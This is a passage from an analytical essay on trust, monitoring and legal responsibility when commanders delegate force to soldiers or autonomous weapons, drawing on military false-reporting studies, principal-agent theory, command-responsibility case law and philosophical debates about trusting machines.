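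The same habits turned up in war zones. Each contact with the enemy required a "storyboard", an illustrated slide describing what had happened, and a senior officer said that some people stopped reporting contacts to avoid making one. A colonel said that American units' ratings of the local forces they advised dropped when a new unit arrived and rose again as it got ready to leave, so the ratings partly reflected the American rotation schedule.

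An officer may feel uneasy the first time he signs for something that didn't happen, but after enough forms he stops seeing the signature as a moral matter. Wong and Gerras call this "ethical fading". They think distance makes it worse, and that most officers who would hate to lie to a superior's face would be more comfortable ticking a false box. If they are right, the captain learns more from a confirmation brief than from a signed certificate that her lieutenant has read the order.

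Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample or count the answers, so their study can't show how many officers file false reports or how often. They claim that Army officers lie "in the routine performance of their duties", but their method can't establish this for the officer corps as a whole. On the other hand, the officers' admissions reflected badly on themselves, and Pentagon staff who received the reports independently said that they didn't believe the data. In *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three*, a reprint of the study's closing part, Wong and Gerras allow that they may merely have identified something that has always existed in the Army and in most large bureaucracies.

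The findings raise problems for both sides of the dispute. Much of the verifying in L1 depends on subordinates' honesty, and if they answer falsely, requiring another certificate produces another false one. Australia's Brereton Report, discussed in the section on law, found far graver false reporting among special forces in Afghanistan. The findings also count against D1, because the values people professed didn't stop them from signing false forms. In a survey that Wong and Gerras cite, 93 per cent of more than 20,000 members of the Army said that its values, including integrity, lined up well with their own.

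Wong and Gerras recommend fewer requirements, and leaders who accept a truthful report of 85 per cent. Physical inspection would also have caught several of the false reports they describe. For example, ordering the vehicles out of the garage would have shown within hours whether the report on them was true.

### Monitoring and punishment

Economists study delegation as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and knows more about how it is going. In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver applied this approach to the armed forces, treating elected civilians as the principals and the American military as a whole as the agent. He was explaining why generals do or don't do what presidents want, so his account needs some adapting before it applies to a captain delegating to a lieutenant.

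In Feaver's account, civilians first decide how intrusively to monitor the military. The military then chooses between working, which means doing what the civilians want in the way they want it done, and shirking, which means following its own preferences. A general who works long hours to delay a policy he dislikes, perhaps by producing frightening cost estimates, is shirking. The military's choice depends on how far its preferences differ from the civilians', how likely the civilians are to detect shirking, and how likely they are to punish it. Monitoring therefore achieves little if the military doesn't expect punishment. Feaver thinks this happened after the Cold War, when civilians still monitored closely but the military shirked more, partly because it disagreed with them more and expected less punishment.

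Feaver's definition of monitoring includes surveillance, but also choosing officers who share the civilians' views, letting rival services and the press raise the alarm, and sending investigators. Most of these methods have counterparts at company level. The captain picks the lieutenant for the job, hears from her first sergeant if something is wrong in the platoon, and can hold an inquiry.

His account explains some of the role of trust in armies without mentioning good will. A captain can monitor her lieutenant less if he wants what she wants, and officer training is partly meant to produce this agreement. The theory fits less well when an order stops being useful. The lieutenant departed from his instructions when he blocked the ford, but he did what the captain would have wanted, so he counts as working. She needs to know why he did it to recognise this, and a monitor who only compared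 his position with his orders would have classed him as a shirker.

With a gun, punishment can work only on the people who build and use it.

### When a check is worth making

In a simple model, confidence and checking can substitute for each other. Suppose a task succeeds with probability *p*, and failure causes a loss *L*. A check prevents a fraction *d* of the failures that would otherwise happen, but causes a loss *c* of its own. The losses can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

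Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. With one, the commander pays *c*, and the remaining expected loss is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking pays when the loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

(1 − *p*)*dL* > *c*

Suppose a captain has a lieutenant who succeeds 95 times in 100 and a sergeant who succeeds 99 times in 100. Each failure causes a loss of 100 units, and a check prevents 80 per cent of failures. Checking the lieutenant prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 units, and checking the sergeant prevents 0.8. A check is worth making if it prevents more loss than it causes. If a check causes a loss of 2 units, perhaps by taking time the captain could spend elsewhere, she should check the lieutenant but not the sergeant. With these numbers, she should check only people whose reliability is below 97.5 per cent.

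The captain skips a check because she is highly confident in the sergeant, and this is much of what people mean when they say that a commander trusts somebody. But the formula doesn't depend on whether the agent is human. If the gun also succeeds 99 times in 100 at the same task, with the same costs, she should treat it as she treats the sergeant. This reasoning suggests that L3 is right and that trust is the same thing as Gambetta's subjective probability.

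The formula also explains several habits that look inconsistent. Armies inspect even their best soldiers before combat because *L* is large. If *L* were 1,000 instead of 100, the check on the sergeant would be worth up to 8, and the captain should make it. Superiors with video feeds supervise people who don't need it partly because the feed has made *c* so small. If *c* is 0.5, even the sergeant is worth watching, though that calculation leaves out the demand on the colonel's attention and the effect on the sergeant. Wong and Gerras's forms have a low *d*. If a certificate prevents only 5 per cent of failures, it is worth at most 0.25 with the 95-per-cent lieutenant, which may not cover the time it takes to fill in.

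However, the captain doesn't know *p*. She estimates it from past checks, so each new check also helps her test that estimate, a benefit the formula leaves out. If she stops checking the sergeant's work, she may not find out for a long time that he has started drinking. Her estimate also comes from ordinary tasks, so she can't rely on it for an unusual case like the bus, whether she has sent a sergeant or a gun.

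### How checking changes behaviour

The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but checking can make the agent perform better or worse. Feaver's account implies that monitoring can raise *p*, because people behave better when they expect someone to catch them.

The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the second possibility in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), a laboratory experiment with students in Zurich. They anonymously paired participants as principal and agent. The agent started with 120 points and decided how many to give up, and the principal received two points for each one given up. Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the group. Agents stated what they would give in each case before they learned the principal's choice.

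A selfish agent would give nothing if free to choose and exactly the minimum if the principal imposed one, so a principal who expected agents to be selfish should always impose the minimum. The agents did not behave as a selfish agent would.

| Minimum available | Average given when the principal imposed it | Average given when the principal left the agent free | Principals who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
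| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 | 26% |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 29% |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 48% |

When the minimum was 5, principals who imposed it received about half as much as those who didn't. When it was 20, the difference nearly disappeared, because the minimum forced the least generous agents to give more, which made up for most of what the others held back. Many agents said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed it than when the principal chose to, so they seem to have resented the principal's decision more than the minimum itself.

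For a captain, this suggests that a routine check on everyone does less harm than one aimed at a single lieutenant. It also raises a difficulty for L1, because the principals in the experiment made some agents less willing just by setting a limit, without inspecting anything.

This experiment is weak evidence about soldiers, though. The participants were students who met once, anonymously, for small sums. A lieutenant has a career to protect, will see his captain again tomorrow, and usually risks his own life if he does the job badly. Inspections are also routine in the military, so he is less likely to take one as an insult. The size of the effect is in doubt even among students. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment in 2012 with the two lower minimums and 476 participants, and mostly found hidden costs too small to make control backfire.

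In the model, a check costing 2 reduces the total expected cost with the 95-per-cent lieutenant from 5 to 3. If he resents the check and becomes careless, it is still worthwhile until his reliability on that task falls below 85 per cent, because it also catches most of the extra failures. The greater danger is that he becomes careless on tasks the captain doesn't check. If his reliability on three of those tasks slips from 95 to 94 per cent, the expected cost rises by 3 in total, which is more than the 2 she gained by checking.

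Testing has no such effect on a gun, so the simple formula fits the gun better than it fits the lieutenant. The captain can test the gun whenever a test is worth the time and resources, but she has to limit her checks on the lieutenant more carefully, because she depends on his willingness for everything she leaves unchecked.

### Reports that agreed and were wrong

Trust and cross-checking can also fail together. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a day in August 2009 when Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of Rangers, elite American light infantry, in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. The fight had lasted twenty hours and would last seven more. The Rangers had climbed from seven thousand to ten thousand feet, several were already casualties, and smoke from a burning ammunition store was drifting up the ridge.

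Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Ramos's snipers, looking through high-powered scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos trusted his men and allowed them to fire. They fired on the wrong place and wounded two fellow Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

Ramos had three sources that agreed, which is the kind of confirmation a careful officer looks for. If each source is wrong one time in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong only once in a thousand times. But if one cause can mislead them all, the figure may be close to one in ten. Men who have just heard that the enemy is approaching, and who are looking through smoke after twenty hours of fighting, may well make the same mistake about moving figures. When the machine gunners confirmed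 what the snipers saw, they may have added much less evidence than Ramos had reason to think.

This account is one man's recollection, written seventeen years later in an article that argues for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions in close combat. Ramos accepts that software might have changed the outcome by comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he objects to letting the machine make the decision. His story doesn't settle whether he is right, because the judgement that failed was human, and he says he had every advantage a ground leader could ask for.

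The case does count against any version of D1 in which trust makes delegated force safe. Nothing in Ramos's account suggests that the snipers or the machine gunners lacked good will, skill or commitment, or that they told him anything they didn't believe. But he needed to know where the other Rangers were, and he could not learn that from his men's loyalty. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

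## What the law asks of a commander who delegates

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can go to prison for crimes her subordinates committed, even if she gave no unlawful order and was far from the scene. The doctrine is a good test of L1 because the people who drafted and applied it had to decide how much a commander must do after delegating the use of force.

### The sources of command responsibility

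The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *In re Yamashita* (1946). General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines, where his troops massacred civilians and prisoners in the last year of the war. American prosecutors listed 123 sets of acts, the first of which covered more than 25,000 victims in Batangas Province. They charged Yamashita with failing to control his troops and so "permitting them to commit" atrocities, but did not claim that he had ordered any of them. According to the Court, a commission of five American officers heard 286 witnesses and sentenced him to hang.

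Yamashita's lawyers argued that he had not violated the law of war because he had neither committed nor ordered a crime. The majority answered that a commander has a duty to take "such appropriate measures as are within his power" to control his troops. Without this duty, they reasoned, a commander could ignore the safety of civilians and prisoners with impunity, and the rules protecting them would largely fail. The judges did not weigh the evidence, so their ruling establishes the duty but does not settle whether Yamashita breached it.

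Justice Frank Murphy dissented. He wrote that American forces had spent months destroying Yamashita's communications and his control over his men, and were now condemning him for having lost that control. Murphy accepted that a commander could deserve punishment for a clear failure to prevent atrocities, but he thought this charge made it a crime to be inefficient while under attack. The majority did not settle what a commander must know to be guilty.

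States wrote the doctrine of command responsibility into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Under *Article 86* (1977), superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that he was committing or going to commit it, and they did not take "all feasible measures within their power" to prevent or repress it. Article 87, as summarised in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders*, requires commanders to make sure their troops know the law, prevent breaches, and punish or report the people responsible for any that occur.

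Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), applies to commanders who knew or "should have known" that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and who failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Suppose the captain's company is holding prisoners near the bridge, and the lieutenant's soldiers shoot three of them. To convict the captain, prosecutors have to prove that the captain had control over the soldiers, knew about the shootings and failed to act.

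Control means the real ability to prevent the crime or punish it. A captain from a neighbouring battalion outranks the lieutenant, but if she can't give him orders or discipline him, she isn't responsible for his soldiers. A militia leader with no rank may be responsible for his fighters if they in fact obey him.

Proving knowledge is harder, and the treaties set different standards for it. If the lieutenant sent a report that three prisoners had been "shot while escaping" on three successive nights, and the captain left it unread, she had the information that Article 86 describes. If she had told him not to send her reports about prisoners, she may have had no such information. In the Čelebići case (2001), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, under a similar rule, that a commander is not guilty merely for failing to look for information. The Rome Statute's "should have known"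 standard more easily covers a captain who chose not to ask.

Which measures are necessary and reasonable depends on the case. The Case Matrix Network, which compiles case law on international crimes, lists examples such as an effective investigation, a specific order to stop and steps to make sure soldiers obey it, disciplinary action, and a report to authorities who are likely to act on it. Preventing crimes and punishing them are separate duties. If the captain could have stopped the second shooting but didn't, she can't make up for that failure by punishing the soldiers after the third.

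These tests concern what the captain could control, what she knew and what she did, not whether she trusted her lieutenant. L1 describes delegation in similar terms. But the law also relies on the lieutenant. He has to know the rules and can go to prison for breaking them, and Article 43 of the Protocol includes an internal disciplinary system in its definition of armed forces. L1 leaves out that the person the captain limits and checks has legal duties of his own.

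### Distance and the Bemba appeal

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese rebel movement. In October 2002 he sent troops into the Central African Republic to help its president defeat a coup attempt, and they murdered, raped and pillaged there. The ICC convicted him in 2016 as their commander and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In June 2018 its Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two.

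The majority based the acquittal mainly on the measures Bemba had taken. They found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it is for a remote commander with troops in a foreign country to investigate crimes, and had treated the poor results of his inquiries as evidence that he hadn't really tried. They held that a commander doesn't have to take every conceivable measure, and that judges should say concretely what he ought to have done instead of listing measures in hindsight. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction.

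The ruling could reward a commander for arranging not to see what her troops do. I think the better reading is that distance changes which measures are reasonable but does not remove the duty to take some. If the captain knows she will be two kilometres from the prisoners, she can put a sergeant from another platoon in charge of them before she leaves. A remote commander must take many of her measures before the troops set out, as must anyone who plans to switch on a weapon and walk away.

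### The Brereton Report

Bemba's difficulties came from geography and a border. Australia's Brereton Report raises the question of whether a commander's chosen style can also reduce what the law expects of him. Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, spent four years investigating Australian special forces in Afghanistan, and the government published a redacted version of his report in November 2020. He found credible information, a lower standard than proof in a criminal court, that 25 soldiers had taken part in the unlawful killing of 39 people. Some patrol commanders, usually sergeants or corporals, had told junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill. Soldiers carried spare weapons and radios to photograph beside the bodies to make the dead look like combatants, and the official reports matched the photographs.

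Brereton found no evidence that commanders from troop level upwards had known of the crimes or been recklessly indifferent to them. He also did not think they had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or detect the crimes. He said few people would have imagined elite soldiers doing such things, so commanders had little reason to suspect it. He added that detailed superintendence of subordinates was "inconsistent with the theory of mission command espoused by the Australian Army", especially in special forces, where patrol commanders have a great deal of independence.

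Samuel White, a legal scholar who trained as an infantry officer, objects to this passage in the Lieber Institute's *Mission Command Responsibility* (2025). He asks how a philosophy of leadership could get round a legal duty. White supports mission command, which he thinks is better than tight central control, but he says it requires commanders to know their people well enough to judge who needs watching. In his view, good commanders question and verify because "trust without understanding is negligence". The law requires a commander to set up supervision, reporting and discipline adequate to the risks, and to act on warning signs, but not to foresee every crime.

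Brereton's view is stronger than White allows. He applied the ordinary tests of knowledge and reasonable measures, and treated mission command as one of the circumstances rather than an exemption, much as the Bemba majority treated distance. His phrase "reckless indifference" also fits Australia's criminal code, which requires recklessness where the Rome Statute uses "should have known". The commanders were also relying on reports from patrols that were staging evidence to deceive them.

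White overstates his case in two places. He compares the mission command argument to Yamashita's defence, but Yamashita's lawyers argued that he had neither committed nor ordered the crimes, and Murphy argued that the Americans had wrecked Yamashita's ability to command. Neither argument was about freedom that a general had chosen to give his subordinates. White also writes that if a commander's systems fail, "the failure belongs to the commander". That is a reasonable principle of leadership, but as a rule of criminal law it would convict officers who had done everything feasible.

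Even so, I think White is right about the duty to look. Bemba could not avoid being far from his troops once they had crossed the border, but the Australian army chose how much independence to give its patrols. If that choice also reduced what its officers had to check, they could lighten their own legal duties by supervising less. Giving patrols great independence seems a reason for more checks that don't rely on their word, such as sending an officer from outside the unit to speak to villagers. Brereton himself criticised a tendency to dismiss local people's complaints as insurgent propaganda or attempts to get compensation. Those complaints were warning signs, and officers could have followed them up without directing the patrols.

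Brereton also held troop, squadron and task group commanders morally responsible for what had happened under them, regardless of personal fault. In September 2024 Australia's defence minister cancelled the medals of some of these officers without a finding of guilt. By contrast, the first person police charged with murder as a war crime, in March 2023, was a former special forces soldier accused of shooting an Afghan man himself.

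### When the subordinate is a weapon

Now suppose the gun on a mast has replaced the platoon, and it fires on the stalled bus and kills the passengers. Command responsibility does not apply directly, because Article 86 concerns a breach "committed by a subordinate", Article 28 concerns crimes by forces, and a gun can't commit a crime. The captain answers for the deaths as the person who used the weapon.

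The commander's main duties are in Article 57 of the Protocol, on precautions in attack. It requires constant care to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian losses. The ICRC also lists duties to refrain from an attack likely to cause disproportionate civilian losses, to give warning where circumstances permit, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the law prohibits it.

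The captain can do most of this before she switches the gun on. Cancelling the attack is harder, because somebody or something has to notice the bus. An operator who is watching can stop the gun. If nobody is watching, the captain needs good reason to believe that the gun will hold its fire or that no bus will come. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 57 requires a human to make these assessments during the attack or requires only that they be made, in which case a sufficiently good machine could make them.

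The duty to minimise harm can also favour using a machine. If an autonomous gun reliably hit fewer civilians than a platoon would, and offered the same military advantage, a captain who chose not to use it might have to justify that decision.

Before any of this, Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the Protocol but began legal reviews of new weapons two years before it was adopted. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, reports that very few states have a robust review programme, perhaps because countries that buy weapons assume the country that built them has already checked.

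Under international law, a prosecutor also has to prove more fault when a commander delegates to a weapon than when she delegates to a subordinate. If the captain should have known that her soldiers were shooting prisoners and did nothing, she can be guilty of their crime under the Rome Statute. If she carelessly sets up a gun that kills bus passengers, she has probably not committed a war crime, because unlawful attacks on civilians generally count as war crimes only if the attacker acted with intent or something close to it. She may still face punishment under national military law for neglecting her duty.

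### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that some autonomous weapons would leave nobody to blame. He had in mind machines that learn from experience and choose targets for reasons of their own. His argument can be set out as follows:

- R1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly be blamed for the wrongful killings it carries out.
- R2. The designers can't fairly be blamed, because they could not predict what the machine would learn to do and may have warned of this.
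- R3. The commander can't, because she does not control which targets it chooses.
- R4. The machine can't, because it cannot suffer, and so nobody can punish it.
- R5. So nobody can, and armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who act independently enough to escape a commander's control but do not understand enough to be held responsible.

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman rejects R3. Sparrow writes that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman replies that by that standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war, because soldiers kill for ends that others set and always share responsibility with the people who direct them. His example is Steven Green, an American private who raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old Iraqi girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Before the murders,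 Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had listed his interests on a mental health screening form as "None other than killing Iraqis". Schieman blames Green completely, but also blames the leaders who kept him on duty, because they had strong evidence that he could not tell whom he was allowed to kill. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot make that distinction has a similar duty to restrict or withdraw it.

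Captor, an American naval mine of the 1970s, shows how a commander might delegate to a machine. When it detected the sound of a submarine, it released a torpedo that homed in on the noise. The navy said Captor could tell Soviet submarines from other traffic, but every such system makes some mistakes. Commanders didn't have to worry about the mine's values, but they remained responsible for where, when and how they laid it.

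This answers R3 when the commander knows, or could find out, what a weapon gets wrong. In Sparrow's hardest case, she could not have known. Schieman answers the objection that blaming her would be unfair with "so much the worse for fairness", since command has always been a heavy burden. But R1 requires someone we can *fairly* blame, so he has not met Sparrow's demand.

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a U.S. Army lawyer writing in 2021, compares an unforeseen failure of an autonomous weapon to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray through an unexpected fault and hits a house. The deaths are a tragedy, but probably nobody has broken the law. The commander must then have the incident investigated, and she becomes liable if she keeps using the bombs without doing so. The same would hold for an autonomous weapon, so a failure could be unforeseeable only the first time.

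That seems right for one fault in one kind of bomb. But software that learns may fail in many unrelated, unforeseen ways, and a thousand copies may fail together before anyone begins to investigate. Miller also admits that investigators may be unable to work out why an AI system did what it did. If they can't, he thinks commanders will have to use the weapon in far fewer situations or stop using it.

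Filler goes further in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), arguing that any accountability gap is an institution's choice, deliberate or negligent. He cites the U.S. Navy, which may remove a captain after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, because she was supposed to build a crew that could sail safely without her. A navy could apply the same rule to weapons now. Someone would then be officially responsible for every death, but losing a command is much milder than a conviction, and the rule doesn't require proof that the captain did anything blameworthy.

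I think the argument fails mainly at R1. When a well-maintained shell falls short and kills a farmer, people may grieve without concluding that the army had no right to own artillery. If nobody could have foreseen the autonomous gun's error, the case resembles that of the shell, and there may be no wrongdoer to find. If somebody could have foreseen it, that person can take the blame. A more troubling possibility is that twenty people each take a small risk that looks reasonable alone, and together they produce a gun that fires on buses. Armies can reduce that danger by making one official answerable for the whole.

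### Corn's argument: who has to do the checking

Corn, an American law professor, proposes such an official. He calls soldiers the original autonomous weapon systems, a comparison that suits L1. Training cannot guarantee that a soldier will obey the law, but armies may lawfully send him to fight because they have reason to be confident that he will. Corn thinks the same test should apply to machines.

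A commander can help create that confidence in a soldier, but not in a machine. A soldier still has much to learn after basic training, and his commander continues to shape him through training, discipline and her own example. Even a replacement who joins mid-battle picks up something of how his unit behaves. A machine reaches the commander finished, and beyond deciding when to use it, she must largely take its judgement on faith. Corn concludes that, for autonomous weapons, the decisive stage for compliance with the law moves from the battlefield to development and procurement.

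He wants armies to define the weapon's task and purpose precisely, so that lawyers know which use they are judging. He wants states to set national standards that every such weapon must meet before it enters service, and lawyers who understand the technology to review each weapon. He also wants more confidence in the machine than in a new soldier, first because the commander can't correct the machine later, and second because experts can examine software for defects, while a soldier's defects may stay hidden until the soldier kills someone. The second reason looks weak beside Miller's warning that investigators may be unable to explain an AI system's decisions.

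Corn would also extend command responsibility to the officials who approve the weapon. If their approval process was objectively inadequate and the weapon then caused a violation of the law, they would be responsible for that violation. He admits that the present doctrine can't support this, because procurement officials don't command anyone. His proposal would therefore require new law, since a court could not reach this result just by interpreting Article 28.

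Corn's own examples suggest that he gives the field commander too small a part. Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against missiles, can't tell a lawful target from an airliner any better than a landmine can tell a soldier from a child. Navies accept it because it fires at fast, low-flying objects at sea, where there is rarely anything else to hit. Someone on the ship still decides when to switch it on, and could do so in the wrong place. Corn is right that this person can't improve the weapon's judgement, but they can avoid using it where judgement is needed.

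### Command responsibility as a model for human control

Miller builds on that remaining power. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, many states have said that such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", without agreeing on what this means. Miller proposes defining it as the control a commander needs to exercise responsible command. A commander doesn't pull every trigger in her unit, so he sees no reason she should have to approve every shot a machine fires. But she must be able to understand what the weapon can and can't do and explain this to her forces, to limit at least where and when it operates, and to investigate when it does something unexpected.

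He imagines a weapon that targets tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a person would. The commander could confine it to a stretch of road far from any town, at hours when few civilians drive, and put up roadblocks. Near a town she would need further controls, such as areas where it may not fire or a person supervising it. If the enemy might jam the link to that person, she would have to be able to program the weapon in advance to stop attacking once it loses contact.

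This is a more definite standard for designing and using weapons than "meaningful human control", and officers already know most of it. It is less secure as an account of criminal liability, because Miller writes as if a commander could be guilty under the existing doctrine for failing to prevent a machine's unlawful act, but the doctrine requires a crime by another person. States would have to create a new offence or rely on their own military law to hold a commander criminally liable for neglecting these controls.

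### What punishment does, and what could replace it

If the lieutenant's soldiers shoot prisoners and a court convicts them, other soldiers have a reason not to do the same. The dead men's families and the army also learn from the conviction that the killing was a crime and who committed it. The captain's liability gives her a reason to supervise.

Much of the deterrence could move to other people. An official who might be prosecuted for approving the gun has a reason to ask for better evidence, as Corn hopes. But he may approve it years before anyone dies, and forty colleagues may sign the same file. He also has a reason to collect signatures that protect him without making the gun safer, a habit Wong and Gerras found among Army officers.

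Repair can prevent a repetition better than punishment can. Jailing one soldier only warns the others. If engineers find the fault that made the gun fire on the bus, they can correct it in every gun of that type, and the army can switch those guns off until then. The families can also receive compensation without anyone having to blame the gun, since Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict liable to pay it for violations.

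No other form of accountability replaces blaming the killer. Justin Watt, the private who risked his life to report Green's crime, said that the men who did it "had to pay", and that a bad conscience was not enough. The families of the bus passengers might see an official convicted of careless approval, but that is a different wrong from killing their relatives. One can answer that nobody murdered the passengers, so there is no murderer to convict, and that a gun will never put on a disguise and slip away from its post as Green did, which is a real advantage. Filler worries that leaders will take comfort in the same answer when they don't deserve to, and treat a killing as something the system authorised instead of something they decided.

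## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

According to D3, machines have neither values nor commitments. Few people would dispute this about the gun on a mast. It is less obvious for a weapon that can plan, adapt to changing situations and prioritize one aim over another, since anyone who deploys it has to know its priorities. *Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, 2018) asks what it would take to trust such a weapon and concludes that soldiers currently have no way to do so.

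### Knowing what a weapon will do and knowing why

Roff and Danks distinguish two kinds of trust, which they call "thin" and "thick" in the slides for their talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. A soldier has thin trust in something when she knows what it will do, and thick trust when she knows why. Thin trust is enough for equipment, because a rifle has no reasons and behaves the same way in the same conditions. But thin trust covers only conditions she already knows. Soldiers need thick trust in one another because battle keeps producing situations nobody trained for, and a soldier who knows what her comrade cares about can still guess what he will do.

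The argument goes like this:

- T1. Trust based on predictability suits equipment.
- T2. A weapon that deserves to be called autonomous will not be predictable enough for this in the complex, changing conditions of war.
- T3. So soldiers who use one need the deeper kind of trust, which rests on understanding its values, beliefs and dispositions.
- T4. The way armed forces now buy weapons, train with them and deploy them keeps soldiers from gaining that understanding.
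- T5. So soldiers currently have no way to trust such a weapon.

The slides put the result as a paradox: more autonomy means less trust, at least for weapons of the near future.

T5 is weaker than D4 because it concerns present practice, and better practice could make it false. Roff and Danks also do not fully accept D3. They say these weapons lack human beliefs and desires, but they also want soldiers to learn the weapons' values and dispositions, which would be pointless if the weapons had none. In the slides, they say such weapons are neither mere tools nor moral agents.

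### How well the premises hold up

T1 is safe as long as conditions stay familiar. T2 depends on the weapons in question. The slides limit the argument to machines that can recognise a shift in context and plan beyond an immediate goal, and they place these "probably" in the near future. Phalanx chooses its own targets but does neither, and sailors can predict it quite well. The argument therefore does not cover many weapons that fit the Pentagon's definition.

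Even for a planning weapon, some kinds of unpredictability don't matter. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks imagines telling a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. He doesn't know in advance how it will move through the room, or what it will consider hostile. The first kind of ignorance is harmless, and mission command deliberately leaves such choices to the subordinate. The second is dangerous because the robot could kill a family hiding behind the sofa. T2 therefore has to make the stronger claim that nobody can predict *whom* the weapon will attack, and that kind of unpredictability would make many uses of the weapon unlawful anyway. Danks doubts that anyone in a military chain of command would want to use a truly unpredictable system. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, starts from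 the same worry but draws a narrower conclusion. It argues that unpredictability affects how, when and where an army may use a weapon, but doesn't support a blanket verdict on autonomous weapons.

This suggests that the captain could get around T3 by using the weapon only in conditions where its behaviour is well known, since thin trust would then be enough, but the enemy also has some control over those conditions. Danks points out that a few pieces of tape can make a self-driving car's software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and he expects an adversary to work hard at similar tricks against weapons. He also says that AI developers have been good at building systems that are reliable in a particular context, but much worse at building ones that detect when the context has changed. Software has improved a great deal since that interview several years ago, but an enemy can also use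 newer software to create unfamiliar situations. T3 therefore still applies to most weapons, because they operate where the enemy can reach them.

T3 should also require that the person trusting can accept the other party's values, because understanding someone's values isn't the same as trusting him. An intelligence officer may understand an enemy general well enough to predict his next move, but that doesn't make her trust him any more. Thick trust, as Roff and Danks describe it, is mostly a way of predicting behaviour in new situations from the reasons behind it. It doesn't require good will or a readiness to feel betrayed, so a machine could in principle qualify without meeting Baier's or Hawley's conditions for trust.

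T4 is a claim about institutions. Corn observes that a machine is already finished when it reaches its commander, which supports this claim. Roff and Danks propose three changes. An army could give each weapon a specialist handler, as it does with working dogs, have the whole unit train with the weapon at boot camp or on low-stakes missions, or change how it develops and buys weapons so that everyone involved understands them and their uses. The slides suggest that all three may be necessary.

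The remedy is sensible, but their own slides give a reason to doubt it. Explaining behavior by reasons, beliefs and desires may not work for these machines, particularly machines that learn. A year of joint exercises taught the captain how the lieutenant thinks because he thinks much as she does. After a year with a machine, she might have many examples of what it did and still not know what they have in common.

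### The case for speaking only of reliance

Mark Ryan and Joanna Bryson think it is a mistake to look for trust in machines. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, sorts theories of trust into rational, affective and normative ones. Affective theories require the trusted party to have emotional states, and normative theories require that others can hold it responsible. AI meets neither requirement. It does satisfy the rational theories, but Ryan argues that these describe a form of reliance, not trust. He was responding to European Commission advisers who wanted people to build a relationship of trust with AI, and he thinks such language encourages people to see human qualities in software.

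Ryan's classification agrees with most of the accounts compared earlier, but it can't persuade anyone who accepts a rational theory of trust. The practical worry about saying that we trust machines is stronger. An officer who says she trusted the gun and it let her down makes it sound like the wrongdoer. If she says she relied on it, the next question is whether she had good reason to, which is what an inquiry should ask.

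Bryson, a computer scientist, sees trust as a relationship between peers. In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), she describes AI as a set of software techniques and "not a thing to be trusted". In a summary on her website, she adds that developers should build AI for accountability, because we would then know for certain who is at fault and wouldn't need trust.

The premise about peers is too narrow. A captain can trust a lieutenant, and a parent can trust a child to post a letter, though neither pair are peers. Knowing whom to hold accountable also wouldn't have shown the captain whether the gun was safe. Good records might establish within an hour that a contractor's careless update made it fire on the bus, but she had to decide that morning whether to switch it on. Bryson's proposal helps her indirectly, because a contractor who expects to be found out will probably take more care.

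There is also a political reason to be wary of the word "trust". *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) notes that armed forces need their personnel to trust these machines enough to use them, and need the public and allies to have confidence in the machines too. This gives armed forces a motive to encourage trust whether or not a particular machine deserves it. The word "reliance" is less useful for that purpose because people are more likely to ask what the reliance is based on.

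### Trusting the people behind the machine

Another answer is that people who say they trust a machine really trust somebody else. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* calls trust in AI a metaphor for trust in those who design or use it. Balis and O'Neill partly agree, suggesting that with more mature AI the trusted party will usually include both the system and its provider. American service members may already think this way. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that their trust in working with AI depends on the machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness, and regulatory oversight. None of these factors is the machine's good will, and regulatory oversight concerns people and institutions.

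This view helps defenders of D1. Engineers and testers have commitments and can betray the people who depend on them, so a captain who switches on the gun may be trusting them in the full sense. Delegating force to the machine would then still rest on trust, and D4 would be wrong about where the difference lies.

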